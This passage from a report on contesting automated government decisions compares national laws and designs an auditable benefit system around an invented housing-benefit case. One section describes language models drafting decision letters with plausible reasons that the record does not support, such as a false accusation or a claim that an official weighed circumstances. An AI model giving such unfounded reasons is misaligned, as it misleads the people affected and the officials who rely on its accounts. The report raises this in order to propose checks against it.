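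Previously they could ask directly and only had to inform that authority. The new route could be slow, since the Future of Privacy Forum reports that several member states have yet to appoint all the authorities they need. However, the amendments do not affect any power to demand documents under other laws, so an ombudsman with strong national powers should use those first.

A further amendment could help detect discrimination. Agencies may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. However, they do not have to check for bias.

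### The United Kingdom's 2025 law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been free to make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. They must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

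These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. This test is better than asking whether an official was involved at all. Approving a list because every light was green would probably not count as meaningful involvement, so people in the position of Revenue NSW's debtors would keep their rights. But the minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and a broad definition could remove those rights from many people at once.

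Oddly, people also lose these particular rights under this test if an agency improves its approval step until an official really does consider each case. They can still ask for the data the agency holds, but the official's reasoning may be as unclear to them as the software's was.

### New Zealand's right to the rules

New Zealand's main rights to an explanation apply whether or not software made the decision. The Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask for the internal rules an agency uses to make decisions about them (section 22) and the reasons for a particular decision (section 23). A committee that helped draft the Act called such rules a kind of internal law, scattered through manuals, circulars and desk files. The business rules in a benefits system are a modern equivalent.

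A member of the public asked the country's Ombudsman how these rights apply to automated decisions. The reply, the Office of the Ombudsman's *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026), advises agencies to keep a clear record of the instructions they give their software and be able to produce it on demand. A statement of reasons must include:

- the agency's findings on the important facts;
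- a reference to the information behind those findings;
- the actual reasons at the time, including any part that AI played.

The last requirement could have exposed the fault in Australia's job seeker system, which even a detailed letter would have hidden. An honest statement under New Zealand's rule would have had to explain why the official chose to cancel the payment rather than leave it alone. Nobody had made that choice, so the agency had no reason to give, and it may not invent one afterwards.

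Actual reasons are harder to give when an agency uses a learned model, because a list of weights like the Dutch scorecard can be accurate and still explain little. The Office of the Ombudsman also considers an agency that uses AI to pick out the important facts from a large file. It advises keeping a record of everything the AI considered, which would help a person notice that the agency had never given the AI a doctor's letter. If the AI had the letter but left it out, the person could find the omission by comparing the letter with the listed facts.

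New Zealand is also considering new rules for automated decisions in welfare. The Ministry of Social Development analysed the effects of the proposed regulation in *Automated decision making in the welfare system* (April 2026, with an addendum in June). If the proposals let software decide more cases, sections 22 and 23 will matter more, and Parliament should say explicitly that they apply to those decisions.

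### Australia's unfinished framework

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations on automated decisions in July 2023. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework, under which:

- people affected by a decision would have a clear route to review;
- departments would state on their websites that they used automation and explain in plain language how it worked;
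- business rules and algorithms would be open to independent experts.

The second was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings, fairness, bias and ease of use.

Publishing the business rules would have been particularly useful. An expert who compared the rule "no reasonable excuse, so cancel" with a statute that now used the word "may" could have found the job seeker fault without seeing anyone's file. But Ms H needed the facts of her own case, because general information on a website would not have told her that the ATO's dates for her job were wrong.

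Progress has been slow. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the government committed in November 2023 to developing a legal framework. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it promised only to consider the monitoring body. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. On 20 July 2026 the government made almost the same promise again in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which lists developing a framework for federal agencies but gives no details or deadline.

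The industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of transparency and a clear code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. A code might be enough if people could enforce it, but DEWR left even a legally required protections framework unfinished for years.

The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes its aims as openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. Chaney reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, though people who answer an MP's survey on this subject may be more worried than most.

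Two smaller changes are further along. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes or substantially contributes to. The privacy regulator has been developing guidance on this, according to LSJ, a legal journal. People will be able to learn from these policies that a system exists, which the complainants in New South Wales did not know, but not what it did in their own case.

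The other change affects how officials write new laws. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) advises departments that commission bills to consider early how computers will be used. It also states that software needs express legal authority to make a decision under an Act. Such guidance in 2021 might have prompted DEWR's officials to ask what their software would do once "must" became "may". The guidance does not help with older software if nobody plans to amend the law that governs it.

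### South Africa's grant checks

South African courts have dealt with the more basic problem of whether people could respond to the software's findings at all. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with little or no income. Regulations of April 2022 required people to apply online, and software checked their bank accounts and government databases.

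The number of grant recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). The government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. The software could count any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

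On 23 January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria found several of the SRD grant regulations unconstitutional. The law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the ruling also requires the government to let people submit new evidence when they appeal. Suppose a woman's cousin pays R900 into her account to buy groceries for their grandmother, and the software counts it as income. An appeal that repeats the same check will give the same result, but if she can submit the cousin's message and the shop receipt, the reviewer has new evidence to consider.

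The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the organisations that brought the case cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The rejection rate is weak evidence of how many applicants were entitled to the grant, but it is what we would expect if appeals could not consider new evidence. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that one judge questioned whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online.

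The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends the order being appealed, so applicants cannot yet count on these improvements. Even if they win, the right to submit evidence will be of limited use unless the agency tells them which deposit it counted.

### How the laws compare

The table sets each regime against the five needs.

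| Regime | Decision and date | Facts used | How they led to the result | Evidence that would change it | How to challenge it, by when, and what happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection rules | That software decided | Yes | Yes, in understandable terms | Partly: how different data would change the result | Right to contest in some cases; no general pause |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not specified | Main elements | The AI's role and the main elements | No | No |
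| UK 2025 law | Information about the decision | Through a data request | Some information | No, but the person can make representations | Human intervention and a right to contest; no pause |
| New Zealand's Official Information Act | Not specified | Yes, with the information behind them | Yes, plus the internal rules | Not directly | No |
| Australian Royal Commission's proposals (not law) | Only that the agency uses automation | No | General explanation and published rules | No | Clear route to review |
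| South African ruling (under appeal) | No | No | No | People could submit new evidence | Appeals must consider it; no pause |

New Zealand's law gives people the strongest right to the facts and reasons behind a decision, and the EU's data protection rules come closest to requiring an explanation of what would change the result. Other laws may fill some of the gaps. For example, many countries require agencies to mention appeal rights in their decisions.

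### Who falls outside these rights?

Many of the people in the ombudsmen's files would not qualify for the EU's or the UK's rights on automated decisions, because an official took part. In Australia's aged care system a delegate approves every classification, and in the job seeker system an official rejected the person's excuse. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, people would keep their rights where a delegate must accept the tool's classification.

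The Dutch risk model is a harder case. Officials never saw the score, so they did not use it to decide on benefits. A parent could argue that selection for a check was itself a significant decision, because new applicants might wait months for their first payment. A court could reasonably reject that argument if the parent's payments continued during the check.

Exceptions for fraud control leave another gap. The GDPR lets countries restrict access rights where this is necessary and proportionate to prevent crime or to protect taxation and social security. The AI Act allows similar restrictions on Article 86. In the UK, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets public bodies withhold a person's risk classification in systems that detect tax evasion or false claims for public money, to the extent that disclosure would stop the system from working effectively.

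That exemption could cover scores in the new Universal Credit test. It would not stop a claimant from asking what data the department holds, or justify a vague decision letter. But exemptions for fraud need a time limit, because one that lasted as long as the suspicion could have kept the 232 Dutch families uninformed for years.

### When an explanation comes too late

Most of these rights work only if someone uses them. Few of the people DHS told about reviews asked for one, and asking for "the logic involved" requires more legal knowledge than asking for a review.

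People who do ask may wait too long for an answer. Under the GDPR's timetable, an agency could lawfully send the explanation more than a week after Robodebt's 21-day deadline for replying. In Australia, people can ask for written reasons for many federal decisions, and the agency generally has 28 days to provide them. Waiting that long would use up all the time older people have to request a review of their aged care class.

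None of the regimes gives people a general right to pause enforcement. The closest is Article 18 of the GDPR, which lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data ask an organisation to restrict its use while it checks. The organisation may still use the data for legal claims or important public interests, and an agency collecting a debt would probably rely on one of these. American taxpayers who object to a math error notice in time are much better protected, because the IRS must cancel the charge.

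### The case for narrower duties

Agencies have good reasons to resist a duty to explain everything. Job seekers receive almost 1.4 million suspensions a year. If an official spent ten minutes writing an explanation of each one, the work would take about 229,000 hours that officials could not spend answering the telephone. If only 2% of people asked for an explanation, it would take under 4,600 hours.

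Cost is a strong argument against individually written letters, but a weaker one against automatic explanations. The provider has already recorded the missed appointment, so software can insert its date, the excuse and the accepted forms of evidence into the letter. The cost is high mainly when the agency never recorded its reasons, which is a more serious problem than the cost of letters.

Some cost estimates also combine the costs of different changes. South Africa's Treasury warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year. At the current R370 a month, adding 10 million people to the grant would cost about R44 billion. Much of the rest presumably comes from raising the grant and the income limit. These are expensive decisions about who should receive help and how much, and a court should be careful about making them for a government. Accepting a shop receipt as evidence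 costs far less and helps people who are already entitled to the grant under existing rules.

Explanations could also help dishonest applicants cheat, especially if organisations follow the EU Court's suggestion and explain how different data would have changed the result, because this could show them which answer to invent. The danger is much smaller if the agency can check the fact independently, as with income that an employer reports. The Court's solution for trade secrets would also work here. The agency would show the sensitive part of the explanation to a regulator, which would decide how much the person may see.

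It makes sense to keep simple software out of the AI Act's heavier requirements. The European Union describes these as responses to risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and a formula that adds up a pension seldom behaves unpredictably. Excluding simple software makes less sense for the right to an explanation, because Robodebt's simple formula left people as confused as any machine-learning model could have. Legislators could base that right on what is at stake instead. An agency that stops someone's income, takes their money or sets their level of care would have to explain the decision without being asked, whatever software it used. A reminder about a missing form would need only a telephone number.

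## How can a system be built so that people can challenge its decisions?

Most legal rights to an explanation help only people who know to ask for one and are able to wait. An agency can do more by building a clear explanation and a quick way to correct mistakes into its software before anyone complains. The ombudsmen's cases point to seven requirements.

| Requirement | Case behind it |
|---|---|
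| A stored record of inputs, rule version, legal basis and result | Robodebt: staff had to search files by hand to find the averaged debts |
| A letter generated from that record | Job seekers: the officer's explanation stayed in the file |
| A pause in enforcement during a dispute | Dutch parents: the benefit ended before officials had checked the evidence |
| An official with the information and power to change the result | Revenue NSW: officials saw only lights; aged care: delegates could not choose another class |
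| A search for similar cases after each correction | Mr D's visa: nobody looked for other people affected |
| A test whenever the law changes | Job seekers: "must" became "may" but the software stayed the same |
| Access that lets an ombudsman replay decisions | Robodebt: the Ombudsman relied on what the departments chose to send |

Researchers call this quality contestability but disagree about how much it covers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it as providing information that a person can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. It contrasts this with a broader definition by Alfrink and colleagues (2023), which includes the possibility of human intervention. The narrow definition is useful for judging explanations, but the casework supports the broad one, because an older person's family could show exactly why a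 care class did not fit and still find nobody able to change it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) likewise treats an explanation without access to evidence and an appeal without clear standards as separate ways a challenge can fail.

### Two people called Grace Miller

An invented example shows how the seven requirements work together. Grace Miller is a school cook who earns £900 a month and pays £650 in rent. Her council pays housing benefit equal to her rent, minus 50p for each pound she earns above £600 a month. She receives £650 − 0.5 × (£900 − £600) = £500.

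Another Grace Miller, a cleaner born on the same day, earns £640 a month. In October the cleaning company leaves her National Insurance number, which identifies each worker, out of its payroll report. The council's software matches the record by name and date of birth instead, and adds the cleaner's £640 to the cook's file. The cook now appears to earn £1,540, so the software cuts her benefit to 650 − 0.5 × 940 = £180.

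Different people often share both a name and a date of birth. If 5,000 people have the same name and their births are spread evenly over 60 years, about 570 pairs of them will share a date of birth.

### The record and the letter

The software should store everything that someone would need to work out the result again.

| Item | Entry for the cook, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Rent £650; £900 from Hillside School, matched by National Insurance number; £640 from Bright Cleaning, matched by name and date of birth only |
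| Rule versions | Benefit calculation 4.2; payroll matching 2.1 |
| Legal basis | Section 14 of the benefit statute (calculation); section 30 (use of software) |
| Calculation | 1,540 − 600 = 940; 0.5 × 940 = 470; 650 − 470 = 180 |
| Result | £500 falls to £180 a month from 7 December |
| People | The director of benefits is legally responsible; no official has looked at the case |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) advises agencies to link each business rule to a section of the law. It also advises them to generate an audit trail that records, step by step, how the rules applied to the facts and that users cannot alter. The office updated the guide with Australia's privacy regulator and the Attorney-General's Department. In Canada, staff of British Columbia's ombudsman told a 2023 conference that people appealing against machine decisions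 need auditable trails, according to BIV's *Machine decision-making BC government must be fair and transparent, conference hears* (2023).

The most useful entry in the cook's record is "by name and date of birth only", because without it the £640 would look as reliable as the £900.

The last row needs two names. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says that an Australian statute authorising automated decisions must make a particular office-holder, such as a minister or the head of a department, ultimately responsible. Someone that senior can answer to Parliament but will never open the cook's file, so the record should also name anyone who has.

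The software then fills in a letter from the record:

> 2 November 2026. **Tell us by 2 December if this is wrong.** From 7 December your housing benefit will fall from £500 to £180 a month. Our computer counted two jobs: £900 a month from Hillside School and £640 from Bright Cleaning. We start from your rent of £650 and take off 50p for each pound you earn above £600, which comes to £470. Bright Cleaning did not give us a National Insurance number, so we matched its record to you by name and date of birth. If you do not work there, call us and we will check with the company. You do not need to send proof. If you dispute the cut by 2 December, we will keep paying £500 until an official has decided. If the official decides the cut is right, you will have to repay the difference. To avoid this, you can ask us to pay £180 in the meantime. If you disagree with the official's decision, you can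 appeal to a tribunal.

The cook can see the mistake at once and has five weeks before she loses any money. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) observes that many policy texts do not specify whether an explanation should come before or after the decision. When an agency is about to reduce someone's income, the explanation should come before the decision.

The letter also tells the cook where a stranger works and what the stranger earns, which is a serious flaw. The council could avoid this by not counting a doubtful match until the employer has confirmed it, because it would then have no reason to send the letter.

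### The pause and the correction

The cook calls on 10 November, and the council keeps paying £500 while its official reviews the decision. If the review takes until mid-January, the pause covers two payments and prevents her from falling £640 short on her rent because of somebody else's job.

If the second job had been hers, she would owe the council that £640, a lot for someone earning £900 a month, so the letter lets her refuse the pause. The council should also collect any repayment slowly, especially if the delay was its own fault.

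A pause protects only people who already receive something. If the software had refused the cook's first application, she would have had no payment to continue and would have needed a quick decision or a provisional payment.

The official opens the record, notices the doubtful match and asks Bright Cleaning for the missing National Insurance number. It belongs to the cleaner. The official removes the £640, runs the same rules again and gets £500.

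Here the official only had to correct an input. In the aged care cases, the inputs could be right and the result still unsuitable, so the official would have needed a legal power to replace it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises departments drafting such a power to consider how it fits with appeals, including whether a tribunal can review the substituted decision. If the tribunal cannot, a family might accept a modest increase and lose the chance to ask for more.

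Agencies should decide what role staff will play before they build anything. The NSW Ombudsman's *Submission to Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2023) includes this among five steps, and warns that merely placing a person on top of an automated process may not be enough to authorise it. The other steps are to include lawyers in the design team, plan how to give reasons, test early and often, and consider asking Parliament to amend the law.

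### The search for other households

The official records the reason for the change as "wrong person, matched without a National Insurance number". The software then lists every decision that relied on the same kind of match. Suppose these decisions affect 1,200 of the council's 60,000 households, and the council has cut the benefit of 310 of them. The council restores those 310 payments immediately, asks the employers for the missing numbers, and finds another 45 households whose files include the earnings of someone else with the same name.

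The council should also look at the cleaner's file. If she claims housing benefit from the same council, her £640 is missing from that file, and she has been receiving £20 a month too much (0.5 × 40). The council caused this error too, so it should correct future payments and write off the past overpayments.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide tells agencies to plan for such repairs before they start using a system, and to consider options from reviewing individual decisions to large-scale waivers. In the example, the plan can be short because the record shows how the software matched each wage. Without that information, staff would have to read 60,000 files.

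The council should also publish the outcome. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, their results and any resulting rule changes. The entry might read: "46 households corrected; payroll matching 2.1 replaced by 2.2, which ignores unconfirmed matches." An adviser in the next town could then ask whether their council uses the same software.

### When the law changes

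In the spring, Parliament amends section 14 so that the first £700 of earnings no longer counts. Because every rule cites the section it implements, the council quickly finds that it must change benefit calculation 4.2. A lawyer reads the new section and works out by hand that the cook should get 650 − 0.5 × 200 = £550. The software still gives £500, so the test fails before the amendment takes effect.

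The tester has to take the expected answer from the statute. If the tester had copied it from the old instructions, the software would have passed the test, as DEWR's did.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide recommends testing each time an agency modifies its system. Such testing would not have caught the job seeker fault, because nobody modified the software. The guide's advice on continuity is more relevant to this fault, as it suggests placing an alert in the system as soon as a policy changes and turning off the affected part if necessary. Agencies should also test whenever the law is amended, even if the software has not changed.

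Some amendments contain no figure to check. If section 14 changed from "must reduce" to "may reduce", the tester would need to confirm that the software stops and refers the decision to an official.

### Replaying a decision

An ombudsman with read-only access to the records and the old rules could check the council's account. They could run calculation 4.2 on the cook's file and get £180, run it again without the £640 and get £500, and then do the same for the other 1,200 households. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide already recommends keeping old versions of the rules in working order where an agency has to make backdated decisions, so the extra work may be small.

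If the Ombudsman's staff had been able to run test cases through the software in 2017, they could have entered a Robodebt case with six months of no income and seen it produce a debt. They could then have checked how averaging worked without relying on the department's assurances, though they would still have needed a lawyer to establish whether the law allowed it.

The tool investigators use to test a decision must be simple. The NSW Ombudsman's submission notes that ombudsmen can compel agencies to give them access but lack deep technical skills. For most offices, a screen where the investigator can change one figure and see how the decision changes would be more useful than the source code.

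Investigators also need a way to find out whether software was involved. In Ombudsman Metropool Amsterdam's *Letter of Concern* (2026), Munish Ramlal writes that people complain about repeated algorithmic checks, or about wrong chatbot answers that the government fails to correct, but rarely about digitalisation itself. Ramlal proposes shared principles for ombudsmen and has sent a draft to colleagues abroad.

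### What explanation methods can and cannot find

The council's benefit calculation follows written rules, so the record can show every step. A learned model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can follow. Researchers have developed methods for explaining such a model's results, and two are especially common.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input influenced a result. One method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. The weights show which inputs matter for people with similar data, and whether they raise or lower the score.

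A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have altered the result. If *x* is the person's data and *f* is the model, the counterfactual is the input *x′* nearest to *x* for which *f(x′)* differs from *f(x)*.

Suppose the council also uses a model to choose households for a fraud check. To keep the arithmetic easy, each household's score starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.0002 for each pound of monthly earnings and by 0.1 for each employer. The council checks households that score above 0.6.

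| | Earnings | Employers | Score | Checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cook's merged record | £1,540 | 2 | 0.708 | Yes |
| Her correct record | £900 | 1 | 0.480 | No |

The cook would learn from an attribution that her earnings added 0.308 to her score and her number of employers added 0.2. A counterfactual might instead show her that the council would not have checked her if her two jobs had paid £1,000 in total. It is equally true that the council would not have checked her if she had earned £1,500 from one job. To decide which counterfactual is nearer to her actual case, someone has to choose how many pounds of earnings count as equal to one employer.

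None of these explanations shows that the input is wrong and the £640 belongs to someone else, because they describe what the model did with the data it had. The cook might even conclude that she should work fewer hours. A plain list of the inputs would help her more, because she knows where she works and could spot the error.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that a wrong input can justify overturning a decision if the correct value would have changed the result. One of its examples of a wrong input is a public record about a different person with the same name. The paper recommends letting people see the data about them and try a limited number of other values in the model. The cook could then enter £900 and one employer, get 0.480, and show that the mistake mattered.

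Huang and Grote also want people to be able to test their own counterfactuals, because they worry that an organisation that chooses what to disclose will pick whichever explanation suits it.

A counterfactual explanation can fail to reveal that a decision followed an unlawful rule. The job seeker who overslept might be told, "We would not have cancelled your payment if we had accepted your excuse." That is true and sounds reasonable, but it leaves out that the law required somebody to consider keeping the payment even if the excuse was rejected.

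Huang and Grote accept that one person can challenge a decision with a counterfactual such as "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview." But this does not establish that the model discriminates against a whole group. Changing one trait at a time can also miss discrimination against people with a combination of traits. If a model would have accepted a Black woman only if she were a white man, changing her race alone or her sex alone would not change the decision. Testing every combination takes 3 counterfactuals for two yes-or-no traits, 7 for three and 31 for five.

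A model can also treat groups differently without using these traits, for instance by using postcodes. Detecting this requires results for many people, such as the Dutch figures on who received the highest risk scores.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more general limit on what an attribution can show. Suppose an attribution shows that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of getting it, which seems absurd. Even if the applicant is right that a larger request shouldn't help, this shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near this case, so the decision about this applicant could still be correct.

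They propose another kind of evidence, called predictive multiplicity. Developers can usually train many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the council trains 100 such models, and 60 would check the cook while 40 would not. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 are wrong about her. If the council has no reason to prefer the model it chose, and its data about her are correct, there is at least a 40% chance that its model is wrong about her.

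An agency could use this signal to send such cases to an official first. But it does not detect a mistake that all the models share. If the council had trained them on files in which officials wrongly marked families as dishonest, all 100 might agree on the same wrong answer.

These arguments are theoretical, but a council could test them cheaply. It could give 300 volunteers an invented file containing one wrong input, show 100 of them the list of inputs, 100 an attribution and 100 a counterfactual, and count how many in each group find the mistake. The volunteers should include people who have trouble with forms, since researchers' usual volunteers may find all three easy to use.

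### When a language model writes the reasons

A language model can turn a record into fluent prose that may not match how the agency reached the result. Given the cook's record, it might write, "We have reduced your benefit because you did not tell us about your job at Bright Cleaning." The employer is right and the explanation is plausible, but the record contains nothing about what she told the council, so the letter would accuse her of something nobody had found.

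In the job seeker case, a similar draft might have included a false statement that the officer had weighed the person's circumstances, which would have hidden the fault that made the cancellation unlawful.

Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide, officials may edit a statement of reasons to make it easier to understand, but users must not be able to alter the audit trail. Although this rule was written for human editors, an agency could let a language model edit statements under the same restriction. Software could then check that every name, date, figure and section number in the edited statement also appears in the record.

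That check would catch an invented figure, but it could miss a wrong cause, such as "because you did not tell us". The letter should therefore state the cause in fixed wording, and the model should only translate the letter or simplify difficult passages.

The problem is harder if the model also helped to reach the result, for instance by summarising a long file for an official. If the agency later asks it for reasons, it will generate new text rather than retrieve a record of what happened. Rerunning the model is also unreliable because it may produce a different summary. New Zealand's Ombudsman already advises agencies to record everything the AI considered. Agencies should also keep the summary the official read and the official's own note of the reasons for the decision.

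An agency can also test whether the reasons its system gives are the real ones. Staff could take 100 old files, change one decisive fact in each, and run them through the system again. If a decision changes but the stated reasons stay the same, those reasons do not explain it.

Some authorities are already using such tools. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *The Ombudsman inquires about municipalities’ use of AI for case processing* (2026) announced letters to six municipalities and a ministry in August. The office asked the municipalities, among other things, how they meet their duties to guide people, take notes and remain impartial, and whether they knew of problematic uses of AI.

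### Why advice has not been enough

The Commonwealth Ombudsman published the first edition of its guide for Australian agencies in 2007, nine years before Robodebt. The checklist in the current edition is not mandatory, and agencies' practice still falls short of the guide. In October 2025 the privacy regulator reviewed the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to make automated decisions. It found some good practice but concluded that agencies could improve what they disclose, according to GovTech Review's *APS disclosure of automated decision-making could be improved*.

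Danish requirements are stricter in principle. *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark* describes a duty of "administrative law by design", under which authorities must map the relevant statutes and unwritten principles while developing their technology and build them into it. But the article also reports that some Danish authorities have lost oversight and control of the systems they use.

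An agency that has lost control of its software cannot produce a record just because an ombudsman recommends one, so it has to require the record in the contract when it buys the system. A government could also require an agency to replay ten test decisions in front of the ombudsman before switching on software that affects people's income. This rule would be easy to enforce, but an office that approves a system may later be reluctant to criticise it, so the ombudsman should confirm only that replay works.

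### Objections

Jay Chalke, then British Columbia's Ombudsperson, recognised that public bodies like automated services because they save money. But he warned in *BC and Yukon Privacy Commissioners and Ombudsman call for strengthened regulation* that efficiency "may come at the expense of important rights to fair treatment", when his office published *Getting Ahead of the Curve* (2021) jointly with privacy regulators and Yukon's ombudsman. Meeting the seven requirements would use up some of the savings.

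Decision records need little storage. If the council makes 720,000 decisions a year and each record takes five kilobytes, a year's records take 3.6 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Adding records to an old system that its original supplier no longer supports could cost far more than storage, as could paying officials to handle disputes. But doing without records also takes up staff time. If staff needed ten minutes to identify each of the 525,648 averaged Robodebt debts, the work took about 88,000 hours.

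A council with an old system could start with the decisions that cut someone's income, and leave routine changes of address for later.

Testing every amendment can delay a change that helps people. If the council is not ready when it is due to start ignoring the first £700 of earnings, it should keep paying the old amount and send the difference later. Switching the software off without a substitute would be much worse for tenants than receiving a £50 increase late.

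If a benefit cut is paused while it is disputed, some people will dispute a correct decision to keep their money for longer. Suppose the council cuts the benefits of 1,000 more households each month, by an average of £200 a month. If every household disputes the cut and officials take two months to decide, the council would pay out an extra £400,000 on each month's cuts. If three-quarters of the cuts were right, it could ask for £300,000 back, though it would not recover all of it. Deciding disputes faster would reduce both the cost and the temptation to dispute correct decisions. The council could also allow only one pause for each decision.

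What-if access carries a different risk, because someone could keep trying figures until the model gives a low score. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk. When the agency cannot check a fact independently, it should let people see and correct their data but not test how changes would affect the score.

A better letter may help a confident tenant more than one who is ill or afraid of officials, so the extra appeals may come mainly from people who already know how to appeal. Those appeals could also lengthen the queue for everyone else. The best answer to this problem is to search for similar cases. If only five of the 46 households in the example complained and the council corrected only those, the other 41 would go on losing money. With the search, one telephone call from the cook is enough to help all 46.

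A challenge process cannot help if nobody affected by a fault calls. The NSW Ombudsman suggested in 2021 that complaints and court cases might be too slow, or too focused on individuals, to deal with systemic faults such as bias, and raised the possibility of requiring continuous outside testing. For the council, that could mean an auditor checking 400 randomly chosen decisions a year against payslips and tenancy agreements. The auditor should get these documents from employers and landlords where possible, so that the result does not depend on which tenants reply.
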